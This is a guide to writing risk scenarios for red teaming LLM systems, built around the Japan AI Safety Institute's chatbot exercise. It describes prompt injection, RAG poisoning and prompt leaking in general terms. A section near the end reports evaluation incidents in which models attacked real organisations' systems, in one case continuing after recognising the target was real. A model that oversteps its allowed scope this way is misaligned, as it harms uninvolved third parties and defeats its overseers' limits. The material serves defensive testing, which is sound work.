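# Developing risk scenarios for red teaming AI systems

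## What a risk scenario is

Red teaming means attacking a system as a hostile person would, to test whether its defences work. Companies have long red teamed their computer networks, and now red team AI systems too. A team cannot try every attack on a system that accepts ordinary language, because the possible inputs have no practical limit. It has to decide beforehand which harms to look for, and it records them as risk scenarios. A risk scenario describes where and how something can go wrong in a given system, what damage would follow, and who would suffer it.

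The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) gives a worked example of an organisation whose AI system answers members' questions using an internal database, which contains confidential information about individual members. Someone poses as a member and asks a question, and the system's reply discloses that member's details.

The place in this scenario is the connection between the database and the system's answers. The cause is a question from an impostor. The damage is the disclosure, and the victim is the member whose details got out, though the organisation probably suffers too, through lost trust or legal trouble. A tester who starts only from the worry that "the chatbot might leak data" does not know which component to probe, what to type, or how to tell a serious leak from a trivial one.

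### The system and the attacks on it

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to generate text in response to input. An LLM system is an application built around such a model, including its data stores, filters, plug-ins and connected software. Many organisations rent the model from an outside firm and build only the rest. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that a secure, well-tested external model does not guarantee the security of the system around it. In the leak, for example, the model may work exactly as its makers intended by answering from the documents it is given, while the fault lies in what the database contains and how the system checks who is asking.

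The example system uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it looks up documents and passes them to the model along with the user's question.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. It works because the application joins the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, to the user's text in a single string, so the model has no firm boundary between the two. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the hostile text, such as a request to ignore the earlier instructions and write a phishing e-mail. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the text in a web page or document that the system later retrieves for someone else.

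Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from. The resulting model misbehaves, sometimes only when a particular trigger appears in the input. Planting false documents in a RAG database is different because it does not affect the model's training, but it can cause similar harm. In one of the Japan AI Safety Institute's sample scenarios, malicious data enters a knowledge database and the system then outputs misinformation.

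### Threat, vulnerability, scenario, procedure

People often use the words "threat", "vulnerability" and "scenario" interchangeably. The table uses the leak to illustrate five terms that this kind of work has to keep distinct. The details in its last two rows are invented.

| Term | What it states | The leak |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A kind of harm that could befall something of value, in any system | One person obtains another person's confidential information |
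| Vulnerability | A weakness in a particular system | The database holds more personal information than the system needs, and nothing ties an answer to the identity of the person asking |
| Risk scenario | Where something can go wrong, how, and what damage follows for whom | An impostor questions the system, which draws on the database and discloses a member's details |
| Attack scenario | A plan for testing one risk scenario: the environment, the point of access and the techniques to combine | In a test copy of the system, enter through the ordinary chat window as a member, use role-play requests to get round refusals, and see whether the output filter stops the answer |
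| Test procedure | The concrete steps and inputs | Put a fictitious member's record in the database, enter twenty fixed prompts five times each, log every reply, and count a success whenever a detail from the record appears |

A threat remains after a vulnerability is fixed. If the organisation deletes the surplus records, the vulnerability is gone, but people will still want each other's confidential information. A vulnerability also does not always lead to damage. The Japan AI Safety Institute gives the example of a weakness that exposes a system's internal workings and harms nobody directly, though an attacker could use it to prepare another attack. General threat lists contain threats and vulnerabilities like these, but the team still has to work out what they would mean in its own system.

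Risk scenarios and attack scenarios are easier to mix up. The institute defines a risk scenario as covering "the locations of potential threats and their impacts", so its worked tables give the risk scenario two columns, one for the area of concern (the component or data flow where the scenario begins) and one for the assumed damage. The attack scenario takes up three more columns, which follow an attack through the system. For the leak, the team first checks whether the database contains more confidential information about members than necessary. It then tests whether an impostor's prompt gets the model to disclose any of it, and finally whether the disclosed information passes the checks on the output and reaches the attacker. Each finding needs a different repair. The team might remove records in the first case, for example, and improve the filter in the last.

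Those two columns leave out the cause. The sample scenarios in the guide's annex include it, which seems the better practice. In one, the Japan AI Safety Institute describes an administrator who uploads a document that users should not see, and users then see it. The place and the damage are nearly the same as in the impostor's case, but there is no attacker, so a stricter identity check would not help.

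A single risk scenario can lead to several attack scenarios, each of which can lead to several procedures. The same inputs can appear in many procedures, because a prompt that disables the system prompt is useful whether the attacker wants harmful text or a destructive command. A team that has run a thousand prompts may therefore have tested only a few risks. Procedures also have to be exact because a language model can give different replies to identical inputs, so an attack that fails once may succeed later. For this reason, the Japan AI Safety Institute asks teams to decide in advance what counts as success and how many times to repeat an attempt.

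### Risk as a set of triplets

The separation of a scenario from its likelihood is much older than LLM systems. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed it with the public disputes over energy and transport in view, and took several of their examples from the safety of nuclear reactors. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. Each answer forms a triplet, and the risk is the whole set:

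$$R = \{\langle s_i, p_i, x_i \rangle\}, \qquad i = 1, 2, \dots, N$$

Here $s_i$ describes a scenario, $p_i$ is its probability and $x_i$ measures the damage.

A risk scenario for red teaming specifies a place and a cause ($s_i$) and the damage and its victim ($x_i$), but not a probability ($p_i$). Kaplan and Garrick call the set of pairs $\langle s_i, x_i \rangle$ a hazard, meaning a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard for anyone who wants to cross it, but the risk is large in a rowboat and small in a liner. In their terms, a newly written risk scenario describes a hazard, and it describes a risk only after the team has judged how likely it is. The Japan AI Safety Institute has teams rate feasibility, which is how easily someone could carry out the attack. This is an imperfect substitute for $p_i$, since an easy attack may still be improbable if nobody has a reason to attempt it.

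A team can estimate the likelihood of a leak that has never happened by using what Kaplan and Garrick call probability, a degree of confidence given what one knows. They distinguish it from frequency, which is the outcome of repeated trials. Where data are scarce, only probability is available, and this makes risk relative to the observer. They mention a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake put in his mailbox. He would have denied that reaching in was risky, and anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Similarly, an administrator who knows that an AI system's database contains confidential files will draw up a different list of scenarios from a security tester who does not, which is a good reason to involve both.

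Kaplan and Garrick also objected to the common formula that risk is probability times consequence. Suppose one scenario has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing 10,000 records and another has a 1 in 2 chance of exposing 20. Both have an expected loss of 10 records, but few organisations would treat them alike. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to describe risk as probability *and* consequence, and to keep the full list of scenarios. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of a university textbook, includes the expected-value formula but presents the set of scenarios as the more general definition. The damage term can also have more than one dimension, such as loss of life and loss of property. For the leak, harm to the member and cost to the organisation would be separate entries.

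Critics of a well-known reactor study argued that no risk analysis can be complete, because the list of possible scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite. They concluded that the scenarios to worry about are the ones nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that the list is infinite but rejected the conclusion that reactors should not be built, because any alternative would need a risk analysis with the same gap. They proposed adding a category, $s_{N+1}$, for all scenarios not otherwise listed, and asking what probability the evidence supports for it. That evidence always includes the fact that nothing in the category has happened yet, since any scenario that had happened would already be on the list.

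That evidence is worth very little for an AI system before release, because the system has no operating history. Unlike accidents such as a burst pipe, attackers also look for whatever the defenders left out. So the residual category probably deserves more weight here than in an industry with decades of records. The Japan AI Safety Institute similarly warns that a real attacker may succeed even if every attack in an exercise fails.

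### The Japanese guide

The Japan AI Safety Institute is a public body that studies and promotes methods for evaluating AI safety. It published the first edition of its red teaming guide on 25 September 2024. It released version 1.10 on 31 March 2025, after red teaming an internal company chatbot that used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and documenting each step. This version consists of a main guide, an annex with practical detail, and sample documents in Japanese. The guide is for businesses that develop or provide AI systems, especially the managers responsible for those systems. It covers LLM systems and includes some material on models that also handle images.

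Version 1.10 of the red teaming guide appears to be the latest. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), dated 31 March, lists it as the released version, and the institute's page for the guide showed no later version at the start of August 2026. However, the guide takes its list of safety perspectives from the institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2024), which the institute revised to version 1.20 in July 2026. The revision updated and expanded the perspectives because of the spread of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. A team that uses version 1.10 of the red teaming guide today should therefore compare its list with the newer one.

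The guide divides the work into three processes with fifteen steps:

- Planning and preparation (steps 1 to 5). The organisation launches a red team, finds the budget and people, and draws up a plan. The team then prepares the test environment and confirms whom to alert if something breaks.
- Planning and conducting attacks (steps 6 to 10). The team develops risk scenarios, turns them into attack scenarios, carries these out, keeps records and closes the exercise.
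- Reporting and improvement (steps 11 to 15). The team analyses the results, has stakeholders review a report and issues a final version. The system's managers then plan and make repairs, and a follow-up checks them, with new attacks where necessary.

In principle, the first full round takes place before release. Later rounds follow when the system or its surroundings change, such as after an update to the system prompt.

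Scenario development is step 6, the first step of the second process. The team sets a schedule and a general scope in step 3, before it knows which scenarios it will want to test. The Japan AI Safety Institute therefore lets the team revise the schedule as scenarios emerge and adjust the scope for each attack scenario.

The team derives its risk scenarios from four inputs:

- **System configuration** shows which components the system has and how information moves between them, and so where a scenario can begin.
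- **Usage patterns** describe what the organisation does with the model's output, which sources the model reads and how the model itself learns or changes, and so by what route an attack could arrive.
- **Information assets** are the information held in or reachable through the system whose exposure, alteration or loss would do damage, such as personal data or company know-how.
- **Evaluation perspectives** are the kinds of safety on which the system is judged, and they determine which sorts of damage count.

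The guide has seven evaluation perspectives for this purpose: control of toxic output; prevention of misinformation, disinformation and manipulation; fairness and inclusion; high-risk and unintended use; privacy protection; security; and robustness. The institute requires a team's scenarios to address all seven. Without them, a team would tend to think only of theft and sabotage, and would miss cases where a user comes across harmful information by accident and no information asset is taken.

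In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, configuration and usage patterns mostly supply the scenario $s_i$, and assets and perspectives mostly supply the consequence $x_i$. The leak depends on all four. If the database held only published manuals, the impostor could ask the same question of a system with the same components, but there would be no confidential details to disclose and the system would not need a high level of privacy protection.

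## Mapping the system and how it is used

A risk scenario begins at a particular place in a particular system, so a red team needs an accurate map of the system before it writes any scenarios. The map consists of diagrams, an inventory of components and a description of the people involved. In the Japanese guide, the attack planner, who designs the red team's attacks, uses the map twice. During planning (step 3), it helps settle the scope of the exercise and shows which kinds of test are possible. At the start of step 6, the planner arranges the map as a flow of information and derives the scenarios from it.

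The managers who build and run the system have its specifications, and its users know what they do with its answers. A planner who works only from documents will map the system as designed, which may differ from the system in use.

### Diagrams and data flows

The Japan AI Safety Institute has the planner start with the system diagram and the network diagram. A system diagram shows the components and what passes between them, while a network diagram shows which machines can reach which others. Comparing the two can reveal connections that the system diagram leaves out. For example, a system diagram may show a database that serves only the chatbot, while the network lets every computer in the office connect to it.

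The institute's reference diagram covers two environments, one for development and one for operation. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) makes a similar division. The training side of its diagram includes a training dataset, the pre-trained model, a fine-tuning dataset and the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. The operating side includes users, external systems that supply data, such as sensors, and external systems that carry out physical actions, such as actuators. The diagram also marks known attacks, including prompt injection and model extraction, which means copying a model by collecting its answers. A team can compare its own system with the diagram and rule out attacks that don't apply, such as poisoning of the fine-tuning dataset if the system doesn't have one.

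The planner then traces each of the model's inputs back to its origin and each output forward to its final recipient, to find out whether someone who manipulates the model's output could attack the rest of the system. Suppose a hotel's assistant reads guests' emails and enters changes in the booking system. Tracing shows that anyone who knows the hotel's email address can send text to the model, and that the model's output can change a reservation. The team can conclude, before writing any hostile prompts, that a stranger's email might cancel another guest's room.

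Many LLM systems contain several models. One may turn the user's question into a search query, another may write the answer, and another may inspect the answer before the user receives it. The Japan AI Safety Institute advises planners to distinguish these models by function, since each receives different text and sends its output to a different place. A diagram with a single box for "the LLM" would leave out two possible attacks. Someone who manipulates the query-writing model changes which documents the system finds, so the answer may be wrong even though the answering model worked properly. An attacker can also address instructions to the inspecting model, because it has to read the hostile text too.

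### Components, privileges and defences

The planner next establishes how the organisation obtained each model. The Japan AI Safety Institute distinguishes five cases. The organisation may have:

- developed the model itself;
- fine-tuned a model that another organisation trained;
- installed an open-source model unchanged;
- installed an open-source model and fine-tuned it;
- left the model with another company and sent it requests through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which programs exchange data.

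Fine-tuning adds training data that could leak or that an attacker could corrupt, so the team has to design tests for both risks. An API adds a communication channel that an attacker could target, so the team may need to include it in the scope.

The team needs to classify plug-ins, libraries and application programs in a similar way, because a component's origin largely determines how they can test it. In black-box testing, the testers have no prior knowledge of a component's internal workings, while in white-box testing they have its specifications and design. In gray-box testing, which the guide treats as a special case of white-box testing, they have partial knowledge.

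| Origin | What testers can usually obtain | Possible tests | What else the team can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial service | Replies to their own inputs, and whatever logs the terms of service allow | As a rule, only black-box | The provider has often dealt with known weaknesses, so recent attack methods deserve more time |
| Open-source software | Source code, settings, logs and, for a model, its internal parameters | Black-box and white-box | An old version with local changes may lack defences against recent attacks |
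| Built in-house | Much the same as for open-source software | Black-box and white-box | Outsiders have probably never tested it |

Commercial models make some scenarios hard to test. The organisation usually does not know what data such a model was trained on, so its red team will struggle to check whether the model leaks personal information from it. The scenario still belongs on the list, with a note that testing can only partly assess it. Attempts to overload the system are also hard to test, because flooding a commercial service with queries may break the licence and disrupt other customers. The team can try this on a component that only its own organisation uses.

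Most systems combine components that testers can inspect with components they can only test from the outside. In the leak example from the previous section, suppose the organisation rents the model but runs its own database and output filter. The testers can read every record in the database and every rule in the filter to find gaps directly, but they can learn how the model behaves only by sending it prompts. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends sorting the components this way before drawing up the overall plan.

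Black-box testing most closely imitates an outside attacker, so it is not always the weaker choice. White-box testing lets a team use a model's internal parameters to tailor prompts against it, which makes it better for imitating an insider. A component's origin limits which kind of testing is possible, but within that limit the team should choose based on which attackers the organisation expects.

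The planner also records the versions of software components, because particular versions of commercial and open-source plug-ins may contain vulnerabilities. A software bill of materials, an inventory of the parts in a piece of software, makes this easier. An AI bill of materials does the same for AI components. When the team cannot safely attack a component, checking its version against known vulnerabilities may be all it can do. If the source code is available, reading it closely may also uncover malicious code.

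The map should record what each plug-in is for and, in a separate entry, what its account permits. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that excessive privileges for plug-ins and libraries leave a system highly vulnerable to manipulation and could lead to significant damage. For example, a plug-in that finds free meeting rooms only needs to read the company calendar. If its account can also delete entries, a manipulated request might wipe the calendar.

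Finally, the planner marks where text passes through each existing defence. An input filter may block prohibited terms, a separate model may screen prompts, or the application may compare each prompt with stored examples of attacks. The model's developers may have trained it on human feedback about its replies. Another filter may block the model's answers, or the application may check them for a canary token, a marker that shows whether the model finished normally.

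A planner who records only that a system has an input filter, and not where it sits or what it examines, would miss two possible weaknesses. If retrieved documents join the prompt after the filter, it will not catch a hostile instruction in a document. A filter that examines only text will also miss a prohibited term inside an image, and the guide warns that attackers may use this route against systems that accept images.

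The guide's annex lists further items to collect, including the system prompt, the API settings, the source of the training data and the results of any red teaming by other organisations. The API settings include rate limits, which restrict how many requests a user can send in a given time and so help the team judge whether someone could exhaust the system by flooding it with requests.

### Three usage patterns

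Two companies can rent the same model and install the same filters but face different risks because they use it differently. The Japan AI Safety Institute sorts these differences into three usage patterns, which concern the model's output, the sources it reads and the model itself.

In the simplest case, a person reads the model's output. A summary or translation can still be unfair or inappropriate, and the model may reveal confidential information from its training or fine-tuning data. More damage is possible when another program acts on the output. Some applications use a model to turn questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A shop manager might ask which orders are late, and the model writes a query that the database runs. If someone words a request so that the model writes a command to delete the orders, the database may run that too. The attacker doesn't need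 a database account, because the application's own account carries out the command. Output that is run as operating-system commands or program code is riskier still, because it can do almost anything that the account running it permits.

*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 works on attacks and defences and records which threats apply to which kinds of system. It divides systems in operation into chat-bots, where users type directly to the model; integrated applications, where a program writes the prompt for the user; and agents, where the model chooses actions and uses tools to carry them out. It lists prompt-to-SQL injection (the attack on the shop's database) and remote code execution (running an attacker's code on someone else's machine) for integrated applications and agents but not for chat-bots. It lists manipulation of a conversation over several turns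 only for chat-bots.

A team can use this classification to shorten its list, but product names are a poor guide to the right category. Moia and colleagues define a chat-bot as a system in which the user fully controls what the model receives. A RAG chatbot does not fit this definition, because its prompt also includes retrieved documents that other people wrote. The paper's table does list the poisoning of RAG documents as a threat to chat-bots, so the team can still use the categories if it checks them against its own data flows.

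The sources that a model reads determine who besides its users can influence it. The Japan AI Safety Institute considers it unlikely that an attacker could reach a system's resources if the system has no access to internal databases or the internet, though users can still try direct prompt injection. If the system reads an internal database, anyone able to add or edit entries could plant hostile text, so the team needs to know who has that ability. If it reads from the internet, strangers can influence what it tells its users by planting instructions in a web page or redirecting the system to their own site.

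The pattern for the model itself covers how it learns. An attacker can poison widely accessible open datasets long before the organisation obtains them. Some systems also learn online, using what users type and what the model replies as further training data or feedback, so an attacker can poison the training through the ordinary chat window. Hostile prompts sent to such a system during live tests may also degrade it, so the guide recommends that teams consider beforehand how far they could restore it to its earlier state.

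The most serious scenarios often combine patterns. If a system reads web pages but only displays text, an instruction planted in a page can mislead the person reading the output. If a system generates commands but reads no outside sources, the attacker has to be one of its users. A system that both reads web pages and generates commands may let a page's author run commands on a machine they could never log in to. The team should therefore consider each source together with each use of the output.

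Some relevant facts fall outside the three patterns. Moia and colleagues identify seven design choices that affect security:

- where the training data came from;
- where the system runs;
- which software libraries it uses;
- whether different users share the same model;
- how prompts reach the model;
- which outside resources it can use;
- whether it continues to learn from its users.

Sharing a model between users can leak one user's data to another if there are no safeguards. The choice to share is easy to overlook because it does not depend on what the model reads or produces.

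Moia and colleagues combine these choices into a short code that describes a system, in which `AR:N`, for example, means no access to outside resources. For a chatbot that runs entirely on a user's device, the code also records that the model learned from public data, the libraries are open-source, users type their prompts, nobody shares the model and it does not continue to learn. Another example is a cloud application that runs programs written by the model to solve users' problems. It shares its infrastructure, fetches content from the internet and collects feedback from users, so the code describing it differs on each of those points. Writing down all seven choices would show a team which facts it has yet to establish, though it probably doesn't need the notation.

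### Personas

The map also has to include people. A persona is a short description of an imagined but typical user. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends basing personas on the expected characteristics of the system's users, because personas help a team imagine what different people might type and how the replies might affect them. Experts in the field where the system will be used can add detail. For a healthcare system, these would include doctors, nurses, pharmacists and lawyers.

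The guide's annex considers users both as attackers and as victims. For possible attackers, the team lists skills and motives. For possible victims, it lists characteristics and the direct or indirect harm they could suffer. In the worksheet for the chatbot exercise, the Japan AI Safety Institute gives the following examples for a scenario in which someone enters malicious prompts:

- The possible attackers include employees who want wider access, unhappy employees who are about to leave, and managers curious about other departments.
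- The possible victims include personnel and accounting staff, departments that handle confidential information, and senior executives.

In a scenario where someone plants false data in the document store, possible attackers include employees with permission to register documents and managers who abuse their power to approve them. Victims include new employees who rely on the store and executives who make company-wide decisions.

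Listing "a departing employee" and "a curious manager" separately is more useful than listing "a malicious insider", because the two would type different things and leave different traces in the logs. The employee may want to copy as much as possible in a short time, while the manager may ask a few careful questions about one department. New employees are also more likely than experienced ones to believe a false document, so knowing who uses the system helps the team estimate how far the damage could spread.

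Some people cause harm without meaning to, like the administrator in the previous section who uploads a restricted document. The Japan AI Safety Institute gives the cause of that scenario as an operating mistake, but lists system administrators and people with permission to register documents in the column for attackers. That heading can mislead a team, as another scenario suggests. For garbled data and typing errors, the institute lists users with technical knowledge and users who test the system's limits, but not an ordinary employee who pastes in text from a damaged file. A column headed "people who could cause this" would probably have produced a better list.

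Personas drawn only from the system's users can also miss people who attack the system without using it, such as the author of a hostile web page or e-mail. To find them, the team has to go back to the data flows and ask who can write to each source.

### The map of the chatbot exercise

The system in the exercise is a chatbot that employees use for security-related work. It answers their questions from internal documents in a store called the knowledge database, which contains company know-how and some personal information. The chatbot was already in service at the company, with basic prompt filtering based on prohibited words and fixed rules. The exercise's final report, which accompanies the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド* (2025), shows the system's architecture.

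The diagram has six numbered data flows:

1. The user sends a question to the application.
2. The application sends a search request to the internal knowledge.
3. The search results come back to the application.
4. The application passes the question and the search results to the model.
5. The model returns an answer to the application.
6. The application displays the answer to the user.

Flow 4 deserves the most attention because it combines text from two sources. Any employee can supply the question through flow 1. The documents arrive through flow 3, so anyone who can register a document can also supply text to the model. A defence that examines only the question would miss the text in the documents.

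The diagram distinguishes malicious from non-malicious actors. In the scenario shown, a confidential document has entered the knowledge database by mistake, and an attacker has planted a contaminated one. The Japan AI Safety Institute says it chose both conditions so that attacks could succeed. The exercise can therefore show what might happen once such documents are in the database, but not how often employees register the wrong file or how easily an attacker could plant a contaminated one.

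From this map, the team can derive several possible scenarios:

- An employee enters a prompt that overrides the system prompt, and the answer discloses confidential information.
- Someone plants false information in the knowledge database, and colleagues receive it as an answer.
- An administrator uploads a restricted document, and employees who should not see it can retrieve its contents.
- An employee overloads the system, and it becomes slow or unavailable for everyone else.
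- An employee gets the model to produce harmful text.
- Garbled or mistaken input makes the answers unstable.

The same map shows that other scenarios are impossible, or at least unlikely. The table gives the reason for each and a change that could make the scenario possible again.

| Scenario | Why the map excludes it | What could bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| A customer or other outsider questions the chatbot directly | Only employees use it | The company opens it to customers, or an outsider obtains an employee's account |
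| Harmful text goes straight to a customer | Employees, including supervisors, check the text first | Employees stop checking carefully |
| Another system runs a command that the model has written | No other system receives the model's output | The company connects one, or an employee copies output into a script |
| A user gets round the permissions on a document | The company does not manage such permissions in this environment | The company introduces them |
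| An attacker plants instructions on a public web page | The diagram shows no internet source | The company adds web search, or an employee uploads a copy of the page |

The first three exclusions come from the Japan AI Safety Institute's final report, which warns that later changes to the specification or added functions could bring such risks back. The last is an inference from the diagram. In the institute's worksheet, the team postponed testing for a mismatch between a user's access to the chatbot and access to individual documents because the environment did not manage access rights. This exclusion is a reason for concern rather than reassurance, because the lack of access controls makes the administrator's mistake more serious. A confidential document in the database may be available to every user.

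The exclusions also vary in strength. The team can check the technical fact that the chatbot has no connection to another system, but employees may skip their review on a busy day. People can undo technical exclusions too. The Japan AI Safety Institute gives the example of a server administrator who builds the chatbot's output into an automated script and loses data. This would require no change to the chatbot, and the diagram would look the same afterwards. A team should therefore ask employees what they do with the answers, and record which exclusions depend on their habits.

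The diagram shows a plug-in and appears to label the model as tuned, but none of the seven scenarios in the worksheet begins at the plug-in or with the tuning data. There may be a good reason, such as a plug-in that only performs searches, but the published documents do not give one. The final report does mention protection against poisoned training data as something to consider later. A team that maps a component but writes no scenario for it should record why.

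### What happens when the map is wrong

A team can check its scenarios carefully and still go wrong if its map of the system is inaccurate. A case from July 2026 shows how such an error can spread, though it involved a test environment rather than a company chatbot. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of how well the company's Claude models could break into computers. Anthropic gave the models capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find secret information hidden on another machine in a fictional setting. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access. But the machines did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that provided the environments.

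Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which its models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. In one, the fictional target had the same name as a real website's domain. The model could not reach the simulated company, so it attacked the real one and obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. In the third, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

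The false assumption affected several later decisions. The instructions set no limits on where a model could search, which would have been reasonable in a sealed environment. Anthropic thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had clearly stated which systems were in scope. The company also ran the tests without the misuse classifiers and monitoring that it uses for its public models, because it wanted to measure the models' underlying abilities. It acknowledges that this is safe only when the environment is properly contained. Because both firms believed the environment was sealed, an attack on a stranger's computer seemed impossible, and they had little reason to prepare for one.

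The error also delayed discovery. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, in a review it began after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything.

Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. This is the company's judgement of its own products, and it was still discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, when it published the account. Some of its evidence also suggests otherwise. In all four runs of the domain-name incident, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, but continued the attack. The model in the third incident stopped after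 reaching the same conclusion. Sealing the environment would have prevented all three incidents but would not have changed how the models behave when they find a real target.

According to Anthropic, the two firms could have found the problem sooner by validating every route to the internet before starting, watching the logs while the tests ran, or examining transcripts or network logs more thoroughly afterwards. A red team can likewise test for connections that a company's system diagram leaves out. It can try to reach the internet from a machine that supposedly has no access, try to open the chatbot without an employee account, and search for scripts that use the model's answers. If any attempt succeeds, the team should correct the map before writing the scenarios.

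## Deciding what must be protected

The map shows where an attack could begin and how far it could spread, but not how much damage it would do. To assess the damage, the Japan AI Safety Institute has the attack planner list the system's information assets and then confirm how strictly the system must satisfy each evaluation perspective.

### Information assets, component by component

The planner goes through the components on the map, notes what information each one contains or can access, and marks the critical items. In the chatbot exercise, the Japan AI Safety Institute named only the company know-how and personal data in the knowledge database. The other components contain assets that are easier to miss.

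For each asset, the team asks what would happen if the wrong person saw it, if someone changed it, and if it became unavailable. These questions cover what security specialists call confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each needs its own answer because the harm can differ. It is harmless for a stranger to read a clinic's opening hours, but if someone alters them, patients may arrive to find the clinic closed.

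The table applies these questions to a chatbot like the one in the exercise. The entries beyond company know-how and personal data are illustrative.

| Component | Asset | If exposed | If altered | If lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge database | Company know-how | Rivals or attackers learn how the company works | Employees follow false instructions | The chatbot cannot answer until someone restores the documents |
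| Knowledge database | Personal data | The people concerned lose their privacy | The company acts on wrong details about someone | Little, if another system has the originals |
| Application | System prompt | Attackers learn the chatbot's rules and write better attacks | The chatbot follows different rules for every user | The chatbot runs without those rules |
| Application | API key and database password | Outsiders use the model at the company's expense or read the database | The application cannot log in | The application cannot log in until someone issues new ones |
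| Tuned model | Model parameters and tuning data | Someone copies the model or works out what it learned from | The model misbehaves, perhaps only on a trigger | The company pays for the tuning again |
| Logs | Employees' questions and the answers | Readers learn which security problems the staff are working on | An attacker hides the traces of an attack | Nobody can investigate an incident |

Credentials such as API keys and passwords are easy to overlook because they are not information about anyone. Exposing one can do as much harm as exposing whatever it gives access to. Before testing, the Japan AI Safety Institute has the red team request any URLs, API keys, user IDs, access rights and logs it needs. An attacker would want the same things, so the planner can use that list as a checklist of what to protect. The planner should also look for credentials in text that the model reads. For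 example, if an employee uploads a server set-up guide that contains a password, a colleague could get the password by asking the chatbot how to set up the server.

The system prompt is an asset for two reasons. An attacker who extracts it, which the Japan AI Safety Institute calls prompt leaking, can use it to write better prompt injections. The leak is also harmful in itself if the prompt contains personal data or other sensitive information. In the exercise, the institute rated the impact of a leaked system prompt as low, and developers can keep it low by leaving secrets out of the prompt.

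The reference documents a chatbot draws on need protection from alteration even when they are public. Companies commonly label documents by how secret they are, for example "internal only". A planner who ranks assets by these labels will put a published manual at the bottom of the list, although a false instruction in it could mislead everyone who relies on the chatbot.

A model can also reveal the data it was trained on. In a membership inference attack, someone analyses a model's replies to work out whether a particular record was in its training data. In the Japan AI Safety Institute's example, a bank trains a model on customers' transactions, and the attack could identify people who have taken out loans. The institute also describes attackers who copy a model and practise on the copy before attacking the original. A model can therefore be worth protecting even if it has no commercial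 value.

### Harm without a leak

Suppose an employee asks the company chatbot how to close a weakness in a customer's firewall. The chatbot finds the right document but gets a step wrong in its summary. The employee follows the summary, so the weakness stays open. Nobody has attacked the system, and every document in the database is intact.

A list of assets would not lead the team to this scenario, because the firewall error arises when the model writes the answer, and no stored information is exposed or altered. The list would lead them to a similar scenario in which somebody had falsified the document, which is an asset.

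Some harmful answers contain nothing that the organisation owns or wants to keep secret. Instructions for making a poison may already be in a public library, and the damage depends on who receives them and what that person does next. The Japan AI Safety Institute points out that inputs can also be hard to judge, because a text and an image may each look harmless but be harmful together. The evaluation perspectives are meant to catch such cases.

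### The ten evaluation perspectives

The Japan AI Safety Institute derived its perspectives from six broad principles: human-centredness, safety, fairness, privacy protection, security and transparency. Each perspective describes a state the system should reach. The definitions in the table are shortened from those the institute gave in April 2026.

| Perspective | The state the system should reach | One of the seven for red teaming? |
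|---|---|---|
| Control of toxic output | The system controls harmful output, such as information on terrorism or crime and offensive language | Yes |
| Prevention of misinformation, disinformation and manipulation | There is a way to check facts in the output, and users make their own decisions without the output easily steering them | Yes |
| Fairness and inclusion | The output contains no harmful bias or unjust discrimination, and all users can understand it | Yes |
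| High-risk and unintended use | People's safety and rights remain protected in high-risk uses, and use for other purposes does not occur or causes no serious harm | Yes |
| Privacy protection | Protection matches the importance of the data | Yes |
| Security | Manipulation does not leak confidential information, change the system or stop it | Yes |
| Explainability | People can check the basis of an output, as far as is technically reasonable | No |
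| Robustness | Output stays stable despite hostile prompts, garbled data or mistaken input | Yes |
| Data quality | The data that the system uses is in proper condition, and its origin is on record | No |
| Verifiability | People can examine the system at every stage, from the model's training to its use | No |

Explainability, data quality and verifiability probably fall outside red teaming because an attack is a poor way to assess them. A developer can look at the application to see whether it displays its sources. The Japan AI Safety Institute's free evaluation tool sends a system test questions and has another AI model judge the replies, but a person assesses matters such as verifiability by filling in a checklist. The institute also warns that red teams struggle to find poisoned training data unless they already have specific poisoned examples or know the statistical characteristics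 of the data.

These three perspectives still affect the scenarios. An administrator who uploads a restricted document causes a data quality failure, which becomes a privacy or security failure when a user reads the document. Red teams also need verifiability, because without logs they may not be able to tell which document an answer came from.

In July 2026, the Japan AI Safety Institute kept all ten perspectives and added two that apply only to AI agents, one on autonomous behaviour and one on interaction with the outside environment.

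### The levels in the chatbot exercise

A system does not have to satisfy every perspective equally strictly, so the planner confirms a required level for each. The team later uses these levels to help decide which scenarios matter most. The Japan AI Safety Institute gave a reason for each level in the chatbot exercise.

It rated three of the seven perspectives high:

- **Toxic output.** The employees work in security and sometimes need information that would be harmful elsewhere, such as hacking methods. The chatbot should provide what their work requires but refuse other harmful material, such as pornography or information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Drawing this line requires finer control than a general ban.
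- **Misinformation.** Employees use the answers in security work, so a false answer that nobody corrects could lead to a security incident at a customer.
- **Security.** The database contains confidential company information, and a leak would do serious damage. The answers also have to be correct because employees rely on them.

It rated two medium:

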